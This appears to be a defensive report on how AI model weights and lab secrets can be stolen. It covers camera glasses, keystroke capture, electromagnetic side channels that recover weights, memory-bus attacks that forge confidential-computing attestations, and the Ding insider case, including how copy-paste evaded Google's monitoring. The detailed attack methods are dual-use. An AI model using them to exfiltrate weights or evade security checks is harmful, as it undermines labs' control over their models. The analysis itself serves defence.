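Camera glasses are harder to keep out than phones because they look like ordinary glasses. According to the FBI, the man who drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans on 1 January 2025 had earlier cycled through the area recording it with Meta's camera glasses. Someone planning a break-in could record doors, guards and server labels in the same way. Guards can't rely on the small light that shows when the glasses are recording. In October 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was disabling it for $60.

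Sites usually have people leave their devices in lockers at the entrance. This works well for phones, but a visitor whose camera glasses have prescription lenses can't see properly without them, so the site has to tell people in advance to bring a pair without a camera. Hearing aids and other medical devices are more difficult because their owners may need them all day. The US rules for secure government rooms deal with such devices separately.

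A device near a keyboard can capture passwords as they are typed, before any encryption protects them. In 2015 the security researcher Samy Kamkar built a recorder into a working USB wall charger that picked up keystrokes from some nearby Microsoft wireless keyboards. The FBI warned companies about such devices the following year. A lab can prevent this by issuing wired keyboards and keeping personal chargers out.

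The sound of typing can reveal which keys someone presses, even on a wired keyboard. In 2023 Joshua Harrison, Ehsan Toreini and Maryam Mehrnezhad put a phone 17 centimetres from a laptop and trained software to recognise each key by its sound, and it identified 95 per cent of the keystrokes. The test favoured the attack, because they had trained the software on recordings of the same laptop and pressed each key many times in a row. An attacker would have to collect similar recordings first. But the attack needs no malware on the protected laptop, which makes it a more practical threat than SmartAttack for anyone who types a password with a phone on the desk.

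Display adapters and video cables attract less suspicion than USB drives. The company Hak5 sells security testers a small box that fits between a computer and its monitor and saves pictures of the screen to a memory card or sends them over Wi-Fi. Software that controls USB ports may not detect the box, because it connects to the video cable. The best protection is to issue all adapters and cables from a controlled stock, mark them, and check regularly that nobody has added or swapped any.

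Repair laptops are the hardest case because technicians often need to connect them for legitimate work. Stuxnet reached the controllers at Natanz through the Windows computers that engineers used to program them. Simpler malware can also cause disruption. In 2012 the US government's response team for industrial control systems reported that a contractor had updated a power plant's turbine controls from a USB drive without knowing it was infected. The malware infected about ten computers, and the plant restarted roughly three weeks late.

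Blocking every port would prevent contractors from making repairs, so a lab can instead keep its own repair laptops on site for them to use. If a contractor brings software, staff can scan it on a separate computer and copy only the necessary files onto a drive the lab owns. These steps take time, and they help only if staff still follow them when a broken server is delaying a training run. The Japanese army's compulsory scan lapsed under similar pressure during an earthquake response.

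### How well detection works

Radio detectors can find a phone that is communicating over a mobile network, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, but they will miss a phone in flight mode that is recording to its own memory. A detector inside the room would also pick up little from a watch that stores stolen data and sends it only after its wearer has left.

Metal detectors can find devices that aren't transmitting, but one sensitive enough to catch a tiny memory card will also react to keys and belt buckles. A nonlinear junction detector can find electronics even when they are switched off, but the operator has to sweep it close to each object. It is of little use among server racks, where almost everything contains electronics, and more useful in an empty meeting room. Guri discusses monitors that detect hidden sound channels by listening for ultrasound. These are expensive, and they give false alarms because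 motion sensors and industrial machinery also produce ultrasound. A skilled attacker can also disguise the signal.

Software that controls USB ports can block unknown devices and log the rest. But it often recognises a device by ID numbers that the device supplies, so an attacker can build one that copies an approved model's numbers. Filling or removing unused ports is more reliable. If a port must stay open, virus scans can catch common malware but may miss tools that nobody has documented, like most of those in Ruby Jumper.

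The military cases suggest how long an infection can last. Agent.btz had appeared on a NATO government's computers four months before the NSA found it on American ones, and investigators couldn't tell how long it had been there. In Japan, about ten months passed between the drive's first use and the discovery. In both cases people noticed the malware because it sent signals or apparently slowed a computer down, so a program that did neither could have stayed longer.

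## Reading model weights from the electromagnetic emissions of chips

A side-channel attack needs no malware on the protected computer, unlike the smartwatch and phone attacks. Researchers have recovered weights from small GPUs by measuring radio emissions with a probe beside the chip, and have picked up much fainter traces of weights from a gaming GPU a metre away. It is hard to tell how much of this would work in a datacenter.

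### Testing guesses against recordings

A chip stores numbers as bits, and changing a bit takes a little current. The current creates an electromagnetic field, so a calculation that changes many bits tends to give off a slightly stronger signal than one that changes few. A probe can pick up this signal, and an oscilloscope can record it.

An attacker who knows a model's inputs can test guesses about its weights against many recordings of the chip's emissions. One recording is not enough to read a weight directly, because everything else on the chip adds to the signal. A neural network multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products. For each possible value of a weight, the attacker works out the product the chip would have calculated and counts the ones in its binary form. This count roughly predicts the signal's strength. After doing this for many inputs, the attacker keeps the guess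 whose predictions best match the recordings.

This method is correlation analysis, which cryptographers developed to extract secret keys. As Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, the measure of fit is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(p − p̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

Here p is the predicted strength for one recording, m is the measured strength, p̄ and m̄ are their averages, and Σ is the sum over all recordings. The result is 1 if predictions and measurements rise and fall exactly together, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

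In an invented example, the secret weight is 5 and the attacker is trying to tell whether it is 3, 5 or 9. The attacker feeds in four known inputs and measures the signal for each.

| Input | Measured signal | Ones if the weight is 3 | Ones if it is 5 | Ones if it is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 39 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 28 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.09** | **0.98** | **0.38** |

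If the weight is 5, the second product is 15, or 1111 in binary, which has four ones. The predictions for this guess average 3 and the measurements average 30. The top of the fraction is 18 and the bottom is √(2 × 170), or 18.4, so the fraction equals 0.98.

Real signals are much noisier. With n recordings, a wrong guess typically shows a correlation of about 1/√n by chance. If the right guess had a true correlation of 0.001, the attacker would need 25 million recordings for that correlation to be five times the chance level.

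The method is practical because the attacker recovers only one weight, or a few, at a time, and an 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values. Once the attacker knows the first weight, they can calculate the chip's running total and test the next one. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of weights, which is daunting for a large model. Mistakes also accumulate, since a wrong weight in an early layer distorts the calculations for later layers.

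### Recovering weights with a probe beside the chip

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) reported the first recovery of a neural network's weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. The researchers targeted a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for devices such as cameras and drones. It ran EfficientNet, an image-recognition network with millions of weights. They removed the heatsink, cooled the board with a fan and placed a probe beside the chip.

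Horvath and colleagues report extracting 9,564 parameters from a network's first two layers, using at most 20 million recordings. Recording took ten days, aligning the recordings took another day or two, and the analysis took about six minutes per weight. The researchers knew the network's architecture and had an identical device on which they could set the weights themselves, to learn when each one affected the signal.

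They also had to know the inputs, but did not have to choose them for the Jetson Nano's 16-bit weights. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of side-channel attacks, describes the inputs as chosen and puts the number of recordings at about 15 million.

The attack produces far more data than it recovers. Each recording of the first layer contained 400,000 samples. At one byte per sample, 20 million recordings would take up 8 terabytes, while the 9,564 parameters take up 19 kilobytes. An attacker who could hide a recorder in a server would still need somewhere to store or process the recordings.

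The same team also attacked a newer board, the Jetson Orin Nano, and recovered 316 weights from one layer after a day of recording. This chip adds up to four products in a single step, so an attacker may have to guess four 8-bit weights together, from more than four billion combinations. An attacker who controls the inputs can avoid this by setting three of the four to zero. The team did not recover the second layer. They thought extracting the full network was beyond their own computing resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

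*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder attack on the Orin Nano, this time against a network that used the chip's Tensor Cores. These units specialise in multiplying whole blocks of numbers and perform most of the calculations in large language models. They multiply the same weight by many inputs at once. The team predicted the combined signal of all the calculations that shared a weight, rather than treating most of this activity as noise. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, again by setting some inputs to zero.

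The new attack typically needed 100,000 to 300,000 recordings, and about 10,000 in the best case. Horvath and colleagues contrast this with millions for BarraCUDA, the earlier attack, but that figure better fits the older Jetson Nano. On the Orin Nano, BarraCUDA needed about 300,000 on average, so the saving was smaller, though the new attack also coped with a faster clock.

### Weak signals at a distance

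The second half of Kraken switched to an Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming GPU running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The team left the GPU intact and put an antenna 25 centimetres away, then 100 centimetres away with a pane of glass in between.

The first test for leakage compared recordings in which one weight stayed fixed with recordings in which that weight changed at random, and found a statistical difference after 300,000 recordings. The difference shows that the signal depends on the weight, but it doesn't reveal the weight's value. The signal also showed how many tokens the model had generated.

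The researchers then tried to identify three weights, one in each of three matrices in the model's first layer. For each, they assumed that the attacker already knew the seven neighbouring weights, which left 5,106 possible values. After 2 million recordings from a metre away, the true value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

| Experiment | Distance | What the attacker had | Recordings | Result |
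|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA, Jetson Nano | Beside the chip | Known inputs | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters |
| BarraCUDA, Orin Nano | Beside the chip | Chosen inputs | Up to 3 million | 316 weights |
| Kraken, Orin Nano | At the chip | Chosen inputs | Typically 100,000 to 300,000 | 288 weights |
| Kraken, RTX 4090 | 1 metre, through glass | Known inputs and seven neighbouring weights | 2 million | One of three weights ranked first |

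Without the seven neighbours, the attacker might have to test up to 2⁴⁴ combinations for each weight, more than three billion times as many. Even that calculation assumes the attacker can vary one number inside the model while holding others fixed. A user of a language model can't do this, because the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers. Horvath and colleagues call the distant attack a proof of concept that is "not yet practical".

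They also point out that a thief may not need every weight. Many companies adapt a free model with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. Someone who already has the free model needs to steal only the additional weights, but there are often hundreds of thousands of them or more.

### Architecture, prompts and answers

A model's architecture leaks much more easily than its weights. Each layer reads and writes memory in its own pattern, which makes the GPU's signal rise and fall over a relatively long time. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues trained software to recognise these patterns on five consumer GPUs. It identified the layers with 97.6 per cent accuracy and their settings, such as filter size, with 94 per cent.

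The antenna fits in a backpack. The software identified layers with about 87 per cent accuracy at five metres, but 42 per cent at seven. A concrete wall made little difference. The attack works best if the attacker has trained the software on the same type of GPU, and it works poorly on designs missing from the training data. It would therefore be least reliable for original architectures, which are the most worth stealing. Google's chips can leak design settings too, according to Gizmodo's *How to Steal an AI Model Without Actually Hacking Anything*.

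Emissions can also expose what a model writes. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) put a probe against a Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer, while it ran the same Llama model. They trained software on tens of thousands of recordings of the emissions produced as the model generated 50 sensitive words, such as names of illnesses. In 97 per cent of new recordings, the software correctly identified which of these words the model was generating. For words outside the training set, it ranked the right token in its top 100, out of about 128,000, in two thirds of cases. They could also reconstruct the general meaning of prompts. The test conditions favoured the attack, as the processor speed was fixed and the replies were short and in a set form. For a lab whose researchers discuss secret ideas with a model, a leaked answer could matter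 more than a few leaked weights.

### Defences and their costs

Mohammadi and colleagues survey these attacks alongside others that use power consumption, timing, memory access or traces left in a shared processor. Many of the shared-processor attacks run entirely in software, from another customer's account on the same machine, and they have mostly revealed model architectures. The survey lists transformers and systems spread over several devices as largely unexplored.

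One defence is masking, which mixes random numbers into the calculation so that the attacker can't predict the signal. Another is shuffling, which changes the order of the multiplications. Both slow the model down, and masking can require redesigned hardware. They are more practical for the small part of a chip that handles encryption keys than for every multiplication in a large model. A third defence, adding artificial noise, uses extra power.

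Metal shielding barely affects speed, though it costs money and takes up space. Governments have long used it against TEMPEST spying, and Horvath and colleagues expect it to stop the leakage they measured at a distance. It doesn't help against someone who gets a probe inside the shield. Preventing that requires inspections and control over who opens the servers.

### From one board to a cluster

None of these experiments used a datacenter accelerator or several GPUs sharing a model. The closest measurements come from Brosch and colleagues, who built a circuit in which they could vary the number of calculations done at once, and measured the whole chip's power consumption. They recovered weights from about 20,000 recordings with one multiplier running, but with eight, wrong guesses still fitted the recordings better than right ones after 100,000. In a simulation without noise, the limit was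 about 15 multipliers.

Measuring a server's power supply is unlikely to reveal a model's weights when the accelerator's thousands of multipliers apply many different weights to one input. When a chip multiplies the same weight by many inputs, as in Kraken, additional recordings can overcome the noise. This helps explain how an antenna that couldn't single out any part of the GPU still picked up a trace of individual weights.

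A larger chip also gives an attacker more places to search. GPUs divide their work among units called streaming multiprocessors. The Jetson Nano has one, the Orin Nano has eight, and Nvidia's H100 datacenter GPU has up to 132. Horvath and colleagues suggest finding each one with a probe and using several probes in parallel, but they did not try this.

Batching, in which a server processes many requests together, could help or hinder the attack. On the Orin Nano, raising the batch from one image to 16, all known to the attacker, increased the recordings needed from about 300,000 to 500,000. Horvath and colleagues filled each batch with copies of one input in their leakage tests on the RTX 4090. A commercial service mixes requests from different users, and an outside attacker doesn't know what the other users' requests contain, so most of the batch would act as noise. An employee who can fill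 a whole batch with their own requests wouldn't have this problem.

Large models also have to be split across several chips. Kimi K3 would nearly fill the memory of eight accelerators with 200 gigabytes each, and a probe beside one of them would pick up only that chip's share of the model. Because the model uses only a small share of its weights for each token, an attacker trying to recover a particular weight would have to record many tokens that don't use it. The attack would be even harder during training, because the weights keep changing while the attacker collects recordings.

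The effect of a server hall's electromagnetic noise on the attack has not been measured. Xiao and colleagues found that a busy Wi-Fi router one metre from the computer lowered their accuracy by about eight percentage points, and much less at two metres. Racks of identical accelerators running the same model at similar frequencies would probably interfere more. Multiple antennas might separate the signals of different GPUs, but the team left this for future work.

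Liquid cooling has not been tested either. In many liquid-cooled servers, a metal plate sits directly on the chip, where it would block a probe and might weaken the signal. Removing the plate would overheat the chip and probably set off an alarm. A probe might still fit beside the chip, where BarraCUDA got its results. The attacker would have to leave the probe there for days, along with equipment that takes billions of samples per second, in a building where technicians regularly open the servers.

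At six minutes per weight, analysing Kimi K3 would take about 32 million years, even with perfect access. To finish in four months, better methods and more hardware would have to make the analysis a hundred million times faster. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, wrote on the blog Computer Architecture Today in April 2026 that no existing side channel can scalably recover the weights of models with billions of them. He expects attackers to aim for coarser information, such as which weights are zero or how many bits each one has, and use it to train a model that behaves similarly. How much this would help with a frontier model is unknown.

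These results support the view of experts who told RAND that leaking a full set of weights was infeasible. The danger is greater for small models on equipment that an attacker controls, such as a camera, a robot or a server on a customer's premises. The attacker can then open the machine, choose every input and record emissions for months without anyone noticing.

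## Tampering with servers by someone who can touch them

Someone who can open a server has quicker options than recording its emissions. In 2025 two groups of academics defeated confidential computing's protection by putting small devices between a server's processor and its memory. Their equipment cost about $50 to $1,000. Neither group stole a language model, but two of their three attacks yielded a signing key that lets an attacker pass off an ordinary computer as a protected one. A lab that trusted a signature made with that key could send its model weights to the attacker.

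### How a lab releases weights to a protected server

On an ordinary rented server, the provider's software can read everything in memory. The most powerful part of that software is the hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual machines for different customers. Confidential computing creates a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that even the hypervisor can't read. Intel's older version, SGX, protects part of a program, called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

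A lab can load a model into such a machine in five steps:

1. The processor reserves memory for the lab's virtual machine and blocks the hypervisor and operating system from reading it.
2. An encryption engine in the processor scrambles data on the way out to the memory modules and unscrambles it on the way back. According to a technical paper by Intel (2026), the hardware derives its main key partly from a random number fused into the chip at manufacture, and never reveals the key to software.
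3. The processor derives a signing key from a secret of its own. The manufacturer issues a certificate confirming that this key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The processor takes a digital fingerprint of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch, and signs it. This signed proof is an attestation.
5. The lab checks the signature, the certificate and the fingerprint. Only if all three are right does it send the key that decrypts the weights. Until then the server holds an unreadable file.

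Nvidia's GPUs extend this area but can't create it alone, because they need a protected virtual machine on the main processor. In the current arrangement, described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the lab checks attestations from both the processor and the GPU, and the GPU releases the session keys only after both checks succeed. Encryption then covers the link between processor and GPU and the links between GPUs. The older H100 left its own memory and the links between GPUs unprotected, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), and Blackwell added encryption for both.

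The design is meant to stop a dishonest cloud administrator or a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor. It also stops a thief who removes memory modules from reading the data left on them. It doesn't stop the server's owner from switching it off, so it offers little protection against sabotage.

### Why the memory encryption leaks

Server processors encrypt the same data identically each time it is written to the same address under the same key. Someone who monitors the connection to the memory can therefore recognise when a value recurs and gradually build a dictionary matching encrypted values to the original data. Intel's paper says that the encryption protects only against an attacker who sees the encrypted data once.

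Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave up the stronger encryption in the server version so that it could protect up to a terabyte.

A dictionary is of little use for reading weights directly. The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks. Each block would hold 32 of Kimi K3's four-bit weights and could take more than 10³⁸ different values, so an attacker would almost never see one whose contents they already knew. Signing is much more exposed because the calculation repeatedly reads from a small table of values, and the order of those reads reveals the key.

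### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

| Attack | Processors affected | Access needed | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained | Effect on Nvidia's GPU protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Third-generation Intel Xeon with DDR4 memory | The memory slots and control of an SGX enclave | About $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestations | None reported |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD server processors with DDR4 memory | The motherboard and privileged access to the server's software | Under €50 | Secrets from protected memory | None reported |
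| TEE.fail | Fourth- and fifth-generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6 and AMD Zen 5, all with DDR5 memory | A memory slot and control of the operating system's core | Under $1,000 | The key behind SGX and TDX attestations, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Work ran on an unprotected GPU and still passed attestation |

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, which only records the traffic between processor and memory. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the team obtained the key within 45 minutes. The Hacker News (2025) put the cost at about $1,000, including the instrument that records the signals.

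Battering RAM interferes with the traffic instead. It makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor doesn't guard. The team, from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, used a related trick in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with firmware that checks for duplicate addresses. Battering RAM defeats those checks by creating the duplicates while the server is running, according to the abstract of *Past the Perimeter* (2026), a talk at TU Graz in Austria. KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

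TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. Chuang and colleagues extracted the attestation key while an Intel machine produced a single signature. The machine was fully updated, and Intel's own checks rated it fully trusted. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes. On AMD's newest processors, Chuang's team recovered signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, even though AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

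The TEE.fail team took a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own, together with a forged one for the main processor, without breaking into an Nvidia chip. They then ran a chat program for a language model with no protection, while its users would have seen a valid proof. The memory of a large accelerator is also harder to tap, because it sits inside the same package as the chip and has no slot where a device could be inserted. An attacker would have to open the package, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, notes that Nvidia excludes such attacks too.

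Earlier research had put the cost of tapping server memory at around $170,000, but the equipment for TEE.fail fits the $1,000 budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker. RAND's experts gave criminals and amateurs the lowest score for defeating hardware protection, which now looks too low for memory encryption. An amateur would still need a method developed by someone else, physical access to the server and control of its software.

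### What a stolen attestation key is worth

An attacker who opens one server can steal what that server is processing. With the server's attestation key, the attacker can also use any other computer, long after leaving the building, to sign false proofs that a genuine, fully updated processor is running the approved software. If the lab's system accepts one of these proofs, it will send the decryption key for the weights to a machine where the attacker can read everything.

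Attackers can also steal the key from a server outside the lab's datacenter. They can buy one of the same type, open it at home and take as long as they like. If the lab accepts any genuine processor, its guards and locks don't prevent this attack.

The attacker still needs a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to contact the lab's key server. An outsider would have to hack into the network or recruit an employee to get them. A landlord who stores the lab's files and carries its traffic may already have both.

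Opening one machine can also expose data on many others if they share a secret. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret Network, a blockchain whose computers all kept the same master key inside SGX enclaves. They extracted a private key from one enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. A lab that gives every server the same decryption key for its weights takes the same risk. Separate keys for each server and session would limit the damage, although every server that runs the full model still has to decrypt all of it.

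### "Out of scope" and the rented server

Intel and AMD did not dispute the findings, but replied that attacks of this kind lie outside their threat model, the set of attackers a product is designed to resist. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position unchanged. AMD ruled out a fix in both *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and its reply to Battering RAM, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. The Hacker News reported that, after WireTap, users were advised to run their servers in secure premises and choose cloud providers with good physical security.

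That advice is reasonable for a lab with its own guarded datacenter, where confidential computing stops hackers and dishonest administrators, and guards deal with anyone who tries to tamper with the hardware. It is more awkward for a lab that rents servers, because the lab uses confidential computing to avoid relying on the provider, and the manufacturers tell it to find a provider it can rely on. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* pointed out this dependence in June 2025, months before the attacks became public.

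The risk to the lab depends on who at the landlord's company turns against it. An administrator working from another city can't insert anything into a memory slot, so the protection works against them. A technician who replaces memory modules can, but TEE.fail and Battering RAM also require control of the server's software, so the technician would need a colleague's help or a maintenance laptop with enough access. The landlord itself has both physical access and control of the software, and so does a government that can compel it to cooperate.

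Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues argue in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that a cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own servers. This is a good argument about the company's management, but it is much weaker for a bribed employee, who doesn't bear the company's losses, and it doesn't cover a government order.

Rezabek and colleagues also point out that an attestation shows which software is running but not where. A dishonest operator could move the workload to an unguarded building, and the attestation would look the same. A lab that inspects a landlord's datacenter before signing a contract therefore can't use ordinary attestation to confirm that its model is still there.

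### Fixes and new attacks

The repeating encryption is built into the hardware, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption engine in existing processors with an update. The researchers expect this type of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Almost a year after TEE.fail, Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026) still describes waiting for a hardware fix as unrealistic.

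Programmers can protect small secrets by mixing in random data that changes every time the program writes to memory. Intel's paper suggests this but notes that it takes up extra space. Adding random data only once just makes the attacker's dictionary longer.

AMD has since made an exception to its policy. In August 2026 it disclosed another physical attack, which could let an attacker run their own code on the small security processor that manages AMD's protection. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes the attack as outside the threat model but lists fixes for four series of server processors, the first of which AMD had released in November 2025. AMD therefore sometimes fixes attacks it considers out of scope, at least where firmware can solve the problem.

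*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack from May 2026 that extracts the secret from which AMD's third-generation EPYC processors derive their attestation keys. On those processors, a hacker could get the most valuable result of the memory attacks without entering the building. Better physical security would not protect a lab from this attack if it still accepts attestations from them.

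### Tying attestation to a known machine

The simplest defense against a stolen attestation key is to accept proofs only from particular processors. The manufacturer's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from, so a forged proof still carries that chip's identity number. If the lab keeps a list of its own chips, it can reject proofs signed with a key from a server that someone bought and opened at home.

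Several schemes let a landlord vouch for its machines in this way. In Sakurai's, the organisation that runs a server signs a certificate for its chip number, and the lab compares it with the number in the attestation. This works for Intel, AMD and Arm processors and added about five milliseconds to each check on Intel machines. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, the Platform Ownership Endorsement. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a standard format for it. Intel's software sets each endorsement to expire after five years by default. If the landlord sold a server after two years, the endorsement could look valid for another three unless the lab learned of the sale some other way. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods.

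Rezabek and colleagues add a second signature, from a separate security chip or a virtual version that the cloud provider vouches for. Their design links the two signatures so that an attacker can't combine proofs from different machines. When the customer rents a whole physical server, the design also checks the hypervisor, which might expose the altered software that TEE.fail needs. Sakurai objects that the extra chip is slow and adds weaknesses. The delay is about half a second at most, which hardly matters to a lab about to load a terabyte of weights, but the added weaknesses might matter.

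The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, comes closest to proving where a chip is. It keeps a shared register that links chip numbers to locations. Checks on an entry include visits by members and radio tags that show tampering, and new entries need a majority vote. This arrangement suits blockchain networks whose participants don't trust each other, but a lab that rents from a few landlords could inspect the sites itself.

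None of these schemes helps if the attacker opens a server that is already on the list, because the forged proof would then carry an approved number. Sakurai explicitly leaves this case to the organisation's physical security.

### Locks, seals and inspections

Locking each rack and recording every opening limits the number of people who could have inserted a device. Many servers also have a switch that detects when someone lifts the lid. Its alarm should go to a separate system, because an attacker who controls the server's software might be able to suppress it.

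Staff normally have to shut a server down to change its memory, so an unexplained shutdown is another warning sign. Because ordinary faults also cause shutdowns, the security team would have to match each shutdown and each opened rack to a repair order, and withhold the key to the weights from any server that doesn't match until someone has looked inside. RAND's hourly patrols at SL3 could easily miss a three-minute attack. The weekly inspections at SL5 would find a device left in place, but not one already removed.

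New servers need checking too, since someone could open one in a warehouse, copy its attestation key and close it again. An inspector might find a broken seal or a foreign part, but couldn't tell that the key had been copied if the server was intact. Sakurai therefore suggests resetting the processor's attestation data when the server is installed, which some Intel chips allow. The reset has to happen after delivery, under the lab's supervision, or the thief could copy the new key as well.

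After a repair, a second person can compare the memory slots with photographs of an untouched machine before the server goes back into service. This takes a few minutes and needs no special equipment. A lab that rents its servers can't see who opens the racks, so it has to write these checks into the contract, along with the right to send its own inspectors.

Better hardware could reduce this reliance on inspectors. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) ask for accelerators that resist tampering and don't depend on the main processor for protection, but they expect manufacturers to need years to develop these features.

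## Employees, contractors and facility staff with permitted access

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the datacenters where it trains AI models. The job gave him access to confidential documents about the datacenters, so he did not need to open a server or break any encryption to obtain them. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing trade secrets. The trial produced an unusually detailed public record of how an insider at a frontier lab got information out and how long the company took to notice.

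### Ding's route out of Google's network

According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding copied the contents of internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. Google had software that monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network. But Eslinger's *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (2026) reports a company security manager's testimony that cutting and pasting had removed the information that identified the material as Google's.

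The uploads began on 21 May 2022 and continued until the following spring. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets. The trade secrets covered Google's TPU chips, its GPU systems, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges did not involve model weights.

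A limit on the volume of outgoing data probably wouldn't have caught him. The Wire China reports that the pages included 4,374 screenshots. At a megabyte each, these would take up about 4.4 gigabytes over a year, well within RAND's suggested limit of a gigabyte a month.

Ding was also looking for work in China. In June 2022 Rongshu, a Beijing startup, offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. That August its chairman asked him to tell colleagues about Google's internal library and to say whether any confidentiality requirements applied. In messages quoted by The Wire China, Ding replied that they applied to the documents, but not to a person's knowledge once they had left the job. He later founded his own company, Zhisuan, and did not tell Google about it or Rongshu. In November 2023 he pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing, promising to replicate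 and upgrade Google's computing platform.

### Why Google took 19 months to notice

On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google's security team noticed. According to The Wire China, some of the 66 files contained information about employees, which made the team suspect that he planned to change jobs and take colleagues with him.

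An investigator questioned Ding by video on 8 December. It was one in the morning in China, and the investigator noticed that the room was very dark. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies of Google's information, and the investigator closed the case. Ding then downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

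On the day of the interview and two other days that week, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his California office to make it look as if he were at work. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) identifies the colleague as one of Ding's former interns. To detect this kind of deception, Google had an alert that compared where an employee's badge was scanned with where they connected to the network. If Ding had connected from a Chinese address on one of those days, the false scan should have triggered the alert. The Department of Justice's indictment doesn't mention such an alert or explain how he got around Google's limits on network access from China.

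Google learned about Ding's Beijing presentation from a tip on 29 December 2023. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Investigators also watched camera footage showing a colleague with his badge. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

Google could have found the earlier uploads three weeks sooner by running the same search before it closed the first case. This would have been the easiest improvement, because the company already had the records. Blocking all uploads from work laptops to personal accounts would have been a stronger safeguard, since it wouldn't depend on recognising the contents. Such a block may be unusually awkward at Google, where staff can keep work and personal files on the same storage service.

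Ding had copied nearly everything by the time a colleague scanned in for him, so a badge reader that also required a fingerprint would have stopped the scans but not most of the copying. He ignored the ban on conflicting employment in his contract. His employer could have checked for outside work earlier, but it would have had to discover a job at a small company in Beijing.

Stricter access limits might have reduced the damage. Prosecutors wrote that Google restricted the stolen secrets to employees whose jobs related to them. Ding's lawyers replied that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that the company's confidentiality labels made no sense. They cited a cartoon marked "Confidential", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury decided that Google had taken reasonable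 measures to protect its secrets, as trade secret law requires, but a company can meet that standard and still give far too many people access.

### Conviction and sentence

The jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the evidence was insufficient and threw those counts out, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria had already found overwhelming evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

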